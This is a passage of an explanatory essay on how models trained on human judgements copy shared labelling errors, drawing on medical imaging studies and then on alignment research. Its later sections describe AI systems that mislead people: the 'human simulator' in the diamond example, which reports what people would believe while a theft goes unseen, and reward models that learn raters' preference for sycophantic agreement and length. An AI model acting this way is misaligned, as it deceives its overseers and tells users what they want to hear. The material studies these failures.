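Later reviews confirm that models usually beat the people they imitate, but by less for experts. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined results from 259 task settings in 78 papers. Average accuracy was 0.55 for judges and 0.64 for their models. The average *C* was only 0.05, but it was 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices. This comparison somewhat favors the models. Most of the settings were laboratory tasks, and Karelaia and Hogarth assumed *C* was zero in many experiments that did not report it. They also calculated the models' accuracy from the lens model equation instead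 of testing them on new cases.

*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) reviewed 1,110 models from 35 studies, covering only tasks that resembled real decisions and gave judges no feedback. The models were more accurate than the judges on 42 of the 52 tasks, with an average gain of 0.07 across all 52. The gain was 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts, and it was zero on the 14 medical tasks.

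Kaufmann and Wittmann also corrected a subset of studies for measurement error and similar problems. The average gain then rose to 0.23, and to 0.35 in medicine. They consider these figures more accurate. However, the correction also made the gain larger for experts than for novices, so the conclusions depend heavily on whether it is applied. The uncorrected figures are closer to what a hospital would observe if it replaced a doctor with a linear model.

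In one of the medical tasks, three pathologists examined biopsy slides from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. They scored nine features and rated the overall severity. According to Dawes, their overall ratings had virtually no correlation with how long the patients lived, and linear models of those ratings did no better. Yet a formula fitted to the survival times could predict survival from the nine feature scores. The slides and feature scores contained information about survival that a model imitating the overall ratings could not recover.

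Armstrong warns that applying an invalid cue more consistently may make judgements worse. In an early study Armstrong describes, experts rated 500 ears of corn to predict the crop. A model of a typical expert closely matched the experts' ratings but correlated little with the actual yield, because the experts gave too much weight to the length of the ear.

### From linear models to neural networks

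*Automated Gleason grading of prostate cancer tissue microarrays via deep learning* (Arvaniti, Fricker and colleagues, 2018) provides a closer comparison with radiology. It describes a neural network trained on one pathologist's markings of prostate tissue from 641 patients. The Gleason score grades prostate cancer by the pattern of its glands. On tissue from 245 other patients, the network's agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.75 with the pathologist who had trained it and 0.71 with a second pathologist. The two pathologists' agreement with each other was also 0.71. The network may agree more with the first pathologist because it learned that person's habits, but a difference of 0.04 is too small to establish this.

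Survival records offered a way to judge the network and both pathologists without relying on either pathologist's labels. In an *Author Correction* (2019), Arvaniti, Fricker and colleagues state that the network's low-risk and intermediate-risk groups differed more significantly in survival than either pathologist's groups did. We would expect this if the network did not repeat the first pathologist's lapses. But only 30 of the test patients died, so the result can't show that the network was more accurate than the pathologist whose labels it was trained on.

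A network should average out a reader's lapses as a linear model does, but it needs far more labels. Goldberg's models had only 11 weights to estimate, which is why 86 patients were often enough. A network with millions of parameters can memorise the lapses instead.

In return, a network can learn rules that a weighted sum can't express. It should therefore keep more of the reader's real knowledge, so a high *C* in the linear studies is less of a concern for networks. But a network can also learn more complicated errors. If a radiologist overlooks nodules only when they lie behind the heart, a network can learn that exception, whereas a linear model with one weight for each feature would tend to smooth it out.

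A network that sees only the image can't learn everything a reader knows. A radiologist who knows that a patient has a fever may correctly diagnose pneumonia from a faint shadow. A network that doesn't receive this information will treat the difference between this label and those on similar shadows as noise. Similarly, Karelaia and Hogarth found that *C* averaged 0.13 when judges had to work out the cues themselves and 0.03 when researchers supplied them, which suggests that the judges were using information missing from the models.

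Dawes's result with random weights depends on experts having already reduced each case to a few relevant numbers, so it does not carry over directly to a network that reads images. Such a network has to learn which patterns of pixels matter, and if all its weights were random, its answers would be useless. For the same reason, the linear studies provide little evidence about mistakes of perception, such as a radiologist missing a nodule. Goldberg's psychologists could misjudge a score's importance, but they did not have to find the score in an image.

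The linear studies also do not capture a judge's tendency to rate consistently high or low, because they measure correlation, which does not change if a judge rates every patient two steps too high. This tendency matters for yes-or-no labels. If a radiologist reports nodules on slight suspicion, a network trained on his labels alone will raise the same false alarms.

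## Errors that all readers share

Adding more readers would dilute the false alarms of a radiologist who reports nodules on slight suspicion, unless the others do the same. An error that most readers make on the same images stays in the labels no matter how many readers contribute. Readers may all miss a finding because it is too faint to notice or because nobody is looking for it. They may also end their search too early, follow the same misleading rule, or leave minor findings out of their reports. Some diseases leave no visible trace in the image.

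When most readers miss faint disease, the labels from the minority who see it can still be enough for a network to rank those images above healthy ones, as in the example of 1,000 images. But the labels contain no information about disease that no reader can see.

### Faint findings

A radiologist's chance of detecting a nodule on a chest X-ray falls steeply as the nodule gets smaller. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* (Düzgün, Taşçı and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with a dummy chest in which radiologists found 82% of nodules at 10 mm, 66% at 8 mm and only 14.3% at 5 mm. If nodules of the same size are equally hard to see, a large panel voting by majority would find nearly all the 8 mm nodules and almost none of the 5 mm ones.

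Small lesions cause the same problem in retinal photographs. In the study by Krause and colleagues, three retina specialists discussed the images and graded 125 of them as mild retinopathy. Before the discussion, the specialists' majority vote had called 58 of these 125 normal. The majority vote of three ophthalmologists called 67 normal, and that of all six doctors called 65 normal. Doubling the panel did not help, as we would expect if the doctors tend to miss the same images.

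A retina specialist then looked for the likely cause of each of the 193 disagreements between the ophthalmologists' majority grade and the adjudicated grade. In 69 of them (36%), the cause was a missed microaneurysm. Another 39 involved artifacts, such as marks from dust or the camera's lens, which can look like microaneurysms. In 33 of these, the majority grade was higher than the adjudicated grade. The same marks recur in many photographs, so readers who mistake them for disease will repeat the error.

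These counts may be too low. The specialists can recover a lesion through discussion only if at least one of them notices it, so the adjudicated grades also leave out any lesion that all three overlooked.

### Unexpected findings

Readers can also overlook something large if they are not looking for it. In a 2013 experiment, Drew and colleagues asked 24 radiologists to search five chest CT scans for lung nodules and inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. According to Brady, 20 of the radiologists did not report the gorilla, although eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it. If these radiologists are typical, only 17% of readers would report it, and a large panel would almost certainly vote to leave it out.

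The gorilla experiment may exaggerate the problem, because a gorilla is not a medical finding. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes a more realistic experiment, in which 50 radiologists searched chest CT scans for lung nodules. The last scan also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Of the 50 radiologists, 33 missed the mass and 15 missed the lymph nodes. Years of experience did not predict who would notice them.

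Hults and colleagues argue that most such experiments do not clearly show inattentional blindness, the failure to see a visible but unexpected object while concentrating on something else. In this one, for example, a radiologist who noticed the breast mass might have started looking for other surprises. This objection affects how we explain the misses but not what a network learns from them, because the labels omit the finding either way.

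Readers' instructions also affect what they miss. Hults and colleagues cite a study of MRI scans from 60 patients with known lesions. Neuroradiologists who read the scans in the usual way missed the lesions in 21 patients. Two radiologists told to look for that kind of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 of the 60 patients. So if developers ask readers only about nodules, the labels are poor evidence that a scan shows nothing else.

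Readers also miss more when a finding is rare. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* cites an experiment on visual search in which people detected about 93% of targets when half the images contained one, but only about 70% when 1% did. At most about 1% of screening mammograms show cancer, so everyone who reads them is subject to this effect. If the effect is as large in radiology, labels from routine screening will contain more misses than labels from a research session in which half the images show cancer.

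### Search that ends too soon

Finding one abnormality makes a reader more likely to miss the next one. Radiologists call this satisfaction of search. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) reports that it can account for up to a third of certain reading errors.

To study the effect, Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, hid semi-transparent faces in photographs of forests, some fainter than others. Eighteen radiologists found a faint face 68.5% of the time when it was the only one in the picture, but only 50.0% of the time when the same picture also contained an easier one. The pictures were otherwise identical, so the faintness of the face cannot explain the difference.

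In a larger experiment with 60 people who had no radiological training, the detection rate fell from 58.3% to 48.1%. They searched for an average of 16.5 seconds before giving up on a picture when they had missed its only face, but for 12.8 seconds when they had found an easy face and missed a faint one. People who searched longer after finding an easy face tended to show a smaller drop in detection.

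Stopping early is probably only part of the explanation. Adamo and colleagues describe an experiment in which radiologists spent as long on chest X-rays with two abnormalities as on those with one, yet missed more of the second abnormalities. The first finding may lead readers to look for others like it, or it may use up some of their attention and memory. Adamo and colleagues conclude that none of these theories explains all the results.

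Faces in a forest are only a rough substitute for tumours in a scan, and 18 radiologists are a small sample. But if the effect is similarly large in real scans, it could turn a finding that most readers report into one that a panel would include only half the time. A network could learn this error, because the image also contains the obvious finding that distracts readers. It would then give a faint nodule a lower probability when a large mass is beside it.

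### Training, grading rules and reporting customs

Readers who have learned the same wrong rule will agree with one another, so comparing their labels will not expose it. In Krause and colleagues' study, retina specialists graded macular edema, a swelling at the centre of the retina, by looking for hard exudates, the yellow deposits that often accompany it. Some counted deposits up to two disc diameters from the centre (a disc diameter is the width of the optic nerve head), while the study's protocol allowed only one. The specialists discovered this discrepancy only because they had not all learned the wider limit.

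How much shared error comes from training is harder to establish. The retina specialists had trained for longer than the ophthalmologists, but their majority vote missed almost as many mild cases, 58 compared with 67 for the ophthalmologists. This suggests that image difficulty matters more than the extra training, although both groups had learned the basics of grading in similar ways.

A grading rule can also leave out part of the disease. Swelling of the retina is hard to see in an ordinary photograph. Diagnosing it properly generally requires a stereoscopic pair of photographs or optical coherence tomography (OCT), which shows the layers of the retina in cross-section. Graders whose rule relies on hard exudates will all mark a swollen retina without them as healthy. Krause and colleagues list this as a key limitation of their study.

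Düzgün and colleagues compared chest X-rays with CT scans of the same patients and counted every nodule smaller than 6 mm as not visible on the X-ray. This rule alone excluded 433 of the 783 nodules on the CT scans, or 55%. The rule was reasonable because radiologists rarely detect such small nodules on X-rays, and the researchers used the labels to test models rather than to train them. But if developers applied the same rule to training labels, a network would learn to ignore small nodules, including the few that a careful radiologist would report.

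Radiologists may also see a finding and choose not to report it. Kulkarni and colleagues cite research showing a large gap between what radiologists see in an image and what they write. Reports usually leave out borderline findings and those that would not affect treatment.

It can be hard to tell whether a radiologist missed a finding or chose not to report it. Hults and colleagues cite a study in which only about 25% of CT reports on patients with an extra rib mentioned it. They present this as an example of doctors overlooking something, but some radiologists may have noticed the rib and left it out because it was harmless. In either case, a network trained on labels from these reports would learn to label most patients with an extra rib as not having one.

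### Information missing from the image

Some diseases are present in the patient but not visible in the image. Düzgün and colleagues found 3,573 abnormalities on CT scans and judged that 1,592 of them (45%) could not be seen on an X-ray of the same patient taken within two weeks of the CT scan. The share was 75% for nodules, and 44% (155 of 350) without the 433 nodules excluded for their size. Some of these were hidden behind bones or the diaphragm, and others were too hazy to show up.

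The radiologists who judged visibility had already seen the CT scan, so they knew where to look. Radiologists with only the X-ray would miss more.

A finding that radiologists cannot see may still affect the pixels in a way that a network could detect, but the network can learn what the pattern means only if the labels vary with it, as labels based on patients' later outcomes might. Düzgün and colleagues' comparison of two commercial AI tools could not reveal this ability because it excluded invisible findings from the scoring, so a tool that correctly marked one received no credit.

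Developers can also remove information by shrinking the photographs. An earlier version of Krause and colleagues' network received images of 299 by 299 pixels, in which a microaneurysm may cover one pixel or less. At 779 by 779 pixels, it covers about seven. The higher resolution raised the AUC for detecting mild or worse disease from 0.952 to 0.984 when the researchers used the adjudicated grades as the reference standard. When they used the specialists' majority vote, the gain was only about one percentage point, because the vote had missed many of the mild cases and finding them did little to raise a network's AUC.

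Sometimes the label contains information that the image lacks. For part of the training set, graders looked at three photographs of each eye and gave the eye a single grade, which the developers attached to all three photographs. A photograph could therefore be labeled "moderate" even if the bleeding was visible only in one of the others.

### Cancers visible on earlier scans

Researchers can look for shared misses by reviewing the earlier scans of women who later developed breast cancer. *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer* reports that up to 50% of these women had visible findings on an earlier mammogram. The findings range from minor signs that look harmless to obvious tumours.

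In *Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening*, Moshina, Gräwingholt and colleagues (2024) reviewed 110 Norwegian examinations that had led to no cancer diagnosis, although all 110 women were diagnosed with cancer by the end of the next screening round. The examinations used tomosynthesis, which produces a series of thin X-ray slices of the breast. Five radiologists from outside the programme first read them separately, mixed with 129 examinations of women without cancer. They then reviewed the cancer cases together, with access to the later images and diagnoses.

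*Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) covers 119 Swiss interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next screening. Three radiologists read the earlier mammograms mixed with 90 normal ones, then discussed any that at least one found suspicious. *The frequency of missed breast cancers* covers 131 cancers in high-risk women whose previous MRI had been negative.

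| Earlier scans | Cancers | Judged missed or visible | Minimal signs only | Nothing to act on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian tomosynthesis, after joint review | 110 | 16% | 29% | 55% |
| Swiss mammograms, after blind review | 119 | 31% | not separated | 69% |
| MRI of women at high risk | 131 | 31% | 34% | 35% |

The main objection to such figures is that hindsight inflates them. A vague shadow looks more suspicious to someone who knows that a tumour later appeared there. *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers* cites a pilot study in which reviewers who knew they were looking at interval cancers classified more of them as visible than reviewers who came across them during routine screening work. One partial remedy, used in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, is to examine the screening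 mammogram before opening the one that led to the diagnosis.

The definition of a miss can matter as much as hindsight. In the Norwegian study, the blind review counted 41 cancers as missed, and the review with full information counted only 18. The blind review required only two of the five radiologists to give a score of at least "probably benign", while the informed review required an obvious sign at the site of the tumour. The word "missed" can also be misleading. In the Swiss study, someone had evidently noticed something in 15 of the 37 women with potentially missed cancers, because doctors had sent them for further tests at the time, including some biopsies, without finding the cancer.

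The separate readings in the Norwegian study help distinguish cancers that most readers miss from cancers that none can see. At least three of the five radiologists flagged 27 of the 110 examinations, so a new panel's majority vote would have caught these. One or two radiologists flagged another 30, and nobody flagged the other 53. But five readers are too few to prove that a cancer was invisible. If one reader in ten would flag it, all five would miss it 59% of the time.

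A flag from a minority of readers is useful only if they flag cancers more often than healthy breasts, and here they apparently did not. At least two radiologists flagged 37% of the women who later had a cancer diagnosis and 60% of the 129 who remained free of cancer. The second group included 39 women whose original screening had raised a false alarm, but even among the other 90 the share was 48%. The comparison is rough because, under Moshina and colleagues' definition, a flag on a woman with cancer counted only if it was at the tumour's site. A stricter threshold than "probably benign" might also have separated the groups better. Even so, these figures give little reason to think that a network could find early cancers just by learning how often readers flag each kind of image.

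### What models learn from these errors

Krause and colleagues' network called only 7 of the 125 mild cases normal, compared with 58 for the specialists' majority vote. Its training labels came from graders and ophthalmologists, and none were adjudicated. If those readers missed mild disease about as often as the doctors in the test did, the network must have learned from the minority who noticed it.

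But the network called 122 of 1,478 normal images diseased, while the specialists' majority did so for only 9. It also graded 75 of the mild cases too high. The low cut-off explains part of both results. The developers had used 3,737 adjudicated images to choose the network's settings, so the training labels were not its only source of information about subtle lesions. The result shows that a model can recover findings that most readers miss, but not how much of the improvement came from the readers' own labels.

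There is less evidence that a model can detect cancer when readers find nothing. Subelack and colleagues ran a commercial AI system on the Swiss mammograms. The system scored each mammogram from 0 to 100 for signs of cancer. It gave scores of at least 50 to 51.4% of the potentially missed cancers, but to only 13.4% of the 82 cancers where the radiologists had found nothing to act on. Subelack and colleagues suggest that the system detected risk in some of these 82 that radiologists could not see. However, 13.4% of women without breast cancer also scored at least 50, so at this threshold the system appears to flag these 82 cancers no more often than it raises false alarms. The system may have learned the radiologists' limits, or the mammograms may have shown no sign of the cancer.

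A model finding something that a particular radiologist missed is weaker evidence. *Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* reports that radiologists in a lung-screening trial missed 8 of 65 nodules or masses on chest X-rays and that a model found 7 of the 8. Many other radiologists might have found those 7 too, in which case the misses were individual errors.

Researchers need to control the labels to test directly whether a model learns a shared error. Hibi, Zhu and Tyrrell (2023), in *Can Machine Learning Be Better than Biased Readers?*, did this with chest X-rays of children. They trained a network on 500 normal images and 500 with pneumonia, and tested it on 624 others. They treated the labels supplied with the images as the readers' consensus and changed some of the training labels to imitate readers' mistakes.

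In one version, they changed 5% to 25% of the labels in each class, which they called random error. In the others, they changed 10% to 50% of the labels in only one class, so the errors were either all false alarms or all misses, which they called systematic error. Both methods made 5% to 25% of all the labels wrong.

Hibi and colleagues trained one network in the ordinary way and another with an added penalty for giving different answers to two randomly flipped copies of the same X-ray. They repeated each experiment five times. The ordinary network's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.79, and the penalized network's ranged from 0.75 to 0.84. The ordinary network lost about half a percentage point of AUC for each additional 1% of wrong labels, and the type of error made no significant difference. The researchers conclude that models can overcome the biases of individual readers.

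That conclusion needs some qualification. The AUC of yes-or-no labels is the average of their sensitivity and specificity. If 5% of the labels are wrong, their AUC is 0.95, well above that of either network. If 25% are wrong, it is 0.75, which the network with the added penalty could match or beat. So if all the simulated readers erred at the same rate, the model could outperform them only when they were quite inaccurate, which is not surprising with just 1,000 training images.

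The more important limitation is that the "systematic" errors fell on randomly chosen images within a class. Let η be the true probability of pneumonia given the image, ρ₀ the share of normal images with the wrong label and ρ₁ the share of pneumonia images with the wrong label. The share of positive labels on images of that kind is then

*q* = ρ₀(1 − η) + (1 − ρ₁)η = ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)η.

If ρ₀ + ρ₁ < 1, an image with a higher η also has a higher *q*. The errors therefore do not change the ranking of the images, and with unlimited data they would not lower the AUC. They only shrink the differences between images, multiplying them by 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁. This factor is 0.5 both when a quarter of the labels in each class are wrong and when half the labels in one class are wrong, which probably explains why the type of error mattered so little. The networks lost accuracy because they had too few images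 to average out the errors and, as Hibi and colleagues observe, because they fitted the wrong labels.

A network learns to repeat misses that depend on the content of the image. Suppose half the pneumonias are faint and readers call every one of them normal. Half the pneumonia labels are then wrong, as in the most extreme version of the experiment, but here the faint cases have the same labels as the normal images. A network that reproduces the labels perfectly therefore gives both the same output. It ranks the obvious cases above the normal images but ranks the faint cases no better than chance, so its AUC is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. More images with the same kind of labels would not raise it.

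Researchers could test this prediction by comparing a model trained without the labels of the faintest cases with one trained without the same number of randomly chosen labels. Chong and colleagues found a similar contrast in text. Language models withstood random label errors but learned human errors that depended on the wording.

Hibi and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation did not account for the content of the images. They argue that if all readers shared a bias, for example because a lesion's edges were ambiguous, training would appear to succeed but correcting the bias would be "near impossible". Their argument is convincing for findings that readers never label, but too pessimistic for findings that a minority of readers report, provided that readers report them more often than they raise false alarms on healthy images.

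## Whether a strong student copies its supervisor's errors

Developers of AI assistants also train models on people's judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare two answers from an assistant and choose the one they prefer. The developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices, then adjust the assistant so that the reward model gives its answers higher scores. The raters are the supervisors and the reward model is the student. The reward model learns an error that most raters make, just as a model trained on radiologists' labels learns to miss a finding that most radiologists miss.

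Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, argues in the essay *AGI Ruin* (2022) that copying human raters' errors would be fatal if the system were powerful enough. Raters' errors are predictable, he writes, so a model predicts their answers best by predicting their errors too. A model that learned perfectly from human feedback would therefore learn a distorted version of what people want.

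The argument has four premises. First, raters' errors must depend on what they are judging, so that a model can predict them. Second, training must favour matching the raters over being right. Third, the student must have enough capacity and data to learn the errors along with the truth. Fourth, something must then search for high-scoring answers, because that search will find the answers that raters overrate. Supervised training meets the second premise by design, and reinforcement learning meets the fourth because it searches for high scores. Experiments are needed to test whether the errors are predictable and whether a capable student learns them.

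An error is learnable if the student can predict it from the input. If one supervisor labels everything, learnable errors include any of the supervisor's mislabeling habits that depend on something in the input.

### The human simulator

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe a hypothetical student that has learned such errors. They imagine an AI system guarding a diamond, in which a model predicts what the security camera will show after a series of actions and people judge whether the predicted video looks good. After some actions, the video would look good even though a thief had replaced the diamond with a fake or tampered with the camera. To predict that video correctly, the model's internal calculations must somehow represent what the thief did. The developers therefore add a second output, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond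 is still there. They train it on people's answers in simple cases where people can be sure.

Two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A direct translator converts the model's internal information about the diamond into an answer, while a human simulator predicts what a person would say after watching the video. They give the same answers in the simple cases. If a robbery is too clever for people to notice, the direct translator reports it, but the human simulator says the diamond is safe.

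Any mistake in the labels gives the human simulator a lower loss than the direct translator. If people answer 1% of the training questions wrongly, the direct translator contradicts those labels, while a perfect human simulator matches every one. Without mistakes the two have the same loss, so accurate labels on easy cases would not determine which one a model learns. A network trained only on nodules that every radiologist sees could learn to detect nodules or to predict what radiologists report, and the difference would show only on fainter nodules.

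Christiano and colleagues offer this as a counterexample, meaning a plausible way for the training to fail. They say it is not obvious which reporter the training would produce.

### A weak model as the supervisor

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used existing models to study what happens when people supervise an AI more capable than themselves. A small language model stood in for the people and a large one for the AI. Both were pretrained, meaning they had already learned to predict text from a very large collection. The researchers trained the small model on correct labels for a task and had it label new examples. They then trained the large model on those labels, errors included. They also trained the large model on correct labels and used its performance as the ceiling for comparison. The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest had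 taken about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest.

In almost every setting, the student was more accurate than its supervisor. The usual explanation of how a medical model beats its readers gives no reason to expect this gain. Here the supervisor is a single model that labels everything, so there are no other readers to average over. It also has no lapses, because it always gives the same output for the same input. All of its error is therefore shared error.

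To measure the gain, Burns and colleagues defined the performance gap recovered (PGR). As *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes it out,

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where each term is a model's accuracy. A student no better than its supervisor scores 0, and one that does as well as if it had trained on correct labels scores 1.

In one of their smaller experiments, the supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 image network that classified 56.6% of the test photographs correctly. The students were two newer networks that had learned from images without labels, and the researchers trained only a simple classifier on top of each. The weaker student reached 60.7% with AlexNet's labels and 63.7% with correct ones, for a PGR of 4.1/7.1 = 0.58. The stronger student reached 64.2% and 74.9%, for a PGR of 0.42. It gained more from AlexNet's labels than the weaker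 student did, but fell further short of the accuracy it reached with correct labels.

The main experiments covered 22 yes-or-no language tasks, finding the best first move in chess puzzles, and predicting which ChatGPT answers raters chose.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | As the student gets larger |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Above 0.2 even for very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rises |
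| Chess puzzles | Near 0 for the smallest supervisors, above 0.4 for some small gaps | Falls |
| Raters' choices | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Little improvement |

Burns and colleagues suggest that the student succeeds because pretraining has already given it most of what the task requires. A model that can write complicated code probably also represents whether the code does what the user asked. The labels then only have to indicate which question to answer, which even fairly inaccurate labels can do. This differs from readers' errors cancelling out, because the information that corrects the labels comes from the student rather than from other labels.

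If so, letting the student depart from its supervisor's labels should help. Burns and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewards the student for confident predictions, even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. It slightly reduced performance when the student was small. Another method, in which each model trains a slightly larger one, helped considerably in chess but little on the language tasks, and not at all in predicting raters' choices.

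In the task of predicting raters' choices, the labels counted as correct were the choices human raters had made, so a student with a PGR of 1 would have recovered all the raters' shared errors too. The other two tasks are better tests of whether a student can get closer to the truth than its supervisor.

### How the student comes to copy errors

Burns and colleagues point out that the gain should disappear with unlimited data. The loss is lowest when the student reproduces its supervisor's outputs exactly, so a student flexible enough to do so would eventually score a PGR of 0. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses a simplified theoretical case in which supervisor and student are models of the same kind. In that case, the student's success also depends on how many examples the supervisor labels.

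The experiments showed the start of this decline. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on the true answers often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. The student had not yet seen any example twice, so it was learning patterns in the supervisor's errors and applying them to new examples, not memorising individual labels. On the language tasks, stopping each run when accuracy peaked would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points, but this method isn't usable because finding the peak requires the correct labels.

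Burns and colleagues also found that, in many of their experiments, the students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. These students must have copied some errors, even where they beat their supervisors. For example, if a supervisor is right on 70% of the questions and the student gives the same answer on 80%, the student repeats an error on at least 10% of the questions.

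Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones. This is surprising, because all of them were trained to imitate their supervisor and a larger network has more capacity to do so. One possible reason is that a larger model represents the true answer more clearly, so a small model's mistakes are more like noise relative to that representation. Burns and colleagues say only that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller ones when data are limited. With much more data, the larger students might have copied more errors.

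### Labels with equal accuracy and different errors

An appendix to the paper comes closest to directly testing whether individual and shared errors affect a student differently. The labels in each comparison were equally accurate and differed only in the kind of error they contained.

The simplest experiment used science questions. A language model converted each question into a long list of numbers, and each supervisor was a weighted sum of only the first *k* of them. The student was a weighted sum of the whole list, so it could copy any supervisor perfectly by giving the remaining numbers a weight of zero. The supervisors learned from 10,000 questions with correct answers and labelled another 13,000 for the student.

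The student could imitate these errors perfectly, and it did little better than its supervisor. It agreed with the supervisor far more often than the supervisor was right, so it had learned many of the errors. Burns and colleagues then took correct labels and reversed enough of them at random to match each supervisor's accuracy. A student trained on those labels was substantially more accurate than the labels, like the networks trained on wrongly labelled digits.

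A third set of labels combined the two kinds of error. The researchers took the labels of a supervisor that used the first 300 numbers and reversed some of them at random. The student reached about the accuracy this supervisor had before the reversals. It removed the random errors and kept those it could imitate. A model trained on many readers' labels should similarly remove individual error and keep shared error.

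For a second experiment, Burns and colleagues went back to training language models on the language tasks. They compared a weak model's own labels with five artificial sets of the same accuracy. To make these, they started from the correct labels and reversed

- random ones,
- those of the longest prompts,
- those of the shortest prompts,
- those of which a strong model trained on correct labels was least sure, or
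- those that this strong model had answered correctly with the most confidence.

The PGR varied greatly between the sets. The student overcame random errors most easily, and often kept improving throughout training on them. It learned to reproduce errors on the longest prompts much faster than it learned a weak model's errors. When trained on a weak model's labels, the student typically improved at first, then picked up the errors.

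In principle, systematic errors can harm the student far more than random ones. Suppose 30% of the labels are wrong and the student has unlimited data. If the errors are random, the student can still answer every question correctly. If they are all on the longest 30% of prompts, it learns to reverse its answer on those prompts and is right only 70% of the time.

In the last experiment, the researchers made imitation trivial by adding a sentence to every prompt. It presented the supervisor's answer as the user's opinion and asked what the model thought, so the student could match the labels just by agreeing. The student's average PGR was 0.002, compared with about 0.2 on the original prompts. With the confidence loss, it was 0.046, down from about 0.8, although the loss still helped on several of the tasks. These students had the same pretrained knowledge as before, so knowledge alone does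 not keep a student from copying its supervisor's errors when copying is much easier than using that knowledge.

The artificial errors are extreme, as Burns and colleagues acknowledge. People do not err at random or on exactly the longest questions. The experiments show that label accuracy alone does not determine how well the student does, but how well it would do with human supervisors depends on the kinds of errors people make.

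### Whether human errors are easier to imitate

Burns and colleagues raise the main objection to their own results. Their students had little practice predicting the answers of smaller language models. But language models learn from text that people wrote, so they have had a lot of practice predicting what people would say, including their common mistakes. A model more capable than its human supervisors would presumably be even better at this. It might find human errors about as easy to copy as the students found their supervisor's errors when the supervisor's answer was in the prompt. Larger students could then copy more errors than smaller ones, the reverse of what the experiments found.

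The results may also be too optimistic because the students had probably seen many of the tasks during pretraining, at least indirectly, in text where people gave the right answers. An AI that exceeded people would have to draw on information that no human text contains, and that information may be harder to bring out. This second worry applies less to the experiment with photographs, because those students had never seen a label of any kind before AlexNet's. The first worry still applies there, because AlexNet is not a person.

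The objection is plausible but incomplete, because human text also contains experts' corrections of common mistakes. A language model may therefore be able to predict both the mistake and the right answer. How often the labels contain the mistake should partly determine which one the model gives after training. Burns and colleagues propose testing this with human supervisors, for example by having schoolchildren aged about nine supervise a strong model.

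They also tried training on correct labels for easy cases only, which resembles the plan for the reporter in the diamond example. Chess puzzles suit this because each has a difficulty rating based on how people did on it. Models trained only on easy puzzles improved on other puzzles up to moderate difficulty, but on the hardest ones they did about as well as before the training, or slightly worse. On the language tasks, large models trained on easy examples often did well on the full range. All the labels were correct, so the poor results on hard puzzles cannot come from copied errors. They show that training on correct answers to easy questions may not improve answers to hard ones.

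### What reward models learn from raters

Reward models provide evidence about real human errors because people supply their labels. The best-documented error is a preference for agreement. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), Sharma and colleagues analysed existing data on raters' choices and found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. An assistant that learns this preference tells users what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy.

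Reward models do pick up the bias towards agreeing with the user. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports tests of five reward models, all of which significantly favoured agreement. The tests separated agreement with users who were right, which a good reward model should favour, from agreement with users who were wrong. The four newer models did much better than the oldest, so the extent of the problem depends on how developers build and train the model.

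*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains why a balanced group of raters would not remove this error. If half the raters lean left and half lean right, their political preferences are individual errors that roughly cancel in a large dataset. But if raters on both sides tend to reward answers that endorse whatever view the user has expressed, that shared tendency does not cancel. The reward model can then learn to reward agreement, even though the data contain equal numbers of prompts from each side.

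Length is a second example. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects earlier findings that the answers raters choose are longer on average than those they reject, and that RLHF greatly amplifies even a slight imbalance. Some of this preference is reasonable, since a longer answer may be more complete. Two methods that reduced the influence of length also made reward models worse at predicting raters' choices, and more than doubled the models' failures on prompts where raters wanted a longer answer. A developer who sees only the choices can't easily tell which part of the preference is mistaken.

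The standard model of such choices, named after Bradley and Terry, helps explain the amplification. It gives each answer a reward *r* and sets the probability that a rater prefers answer *A* to answer *B* at

1 / (1 + e^−(*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ)).

Suppose raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time. A reward model that learns this small error exactly gives the longer answer an advantage of log(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.20. But an assistant that always gives the answer with the highest reward will choose the longer one every time. Developers usually limit how far training can move the assistant from its starting point, which weakens this effect without removing it.

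In the chess experiment described earlier, always playing the most likely move removed the players' blunders, because different players blundered in different ways. Here, always choosing the option with the highest reward turns a slight shared preference into a fixed rule. Whether always taking the top-scoring option helps or harms depends on whether the errors are scattered or all in one direction.

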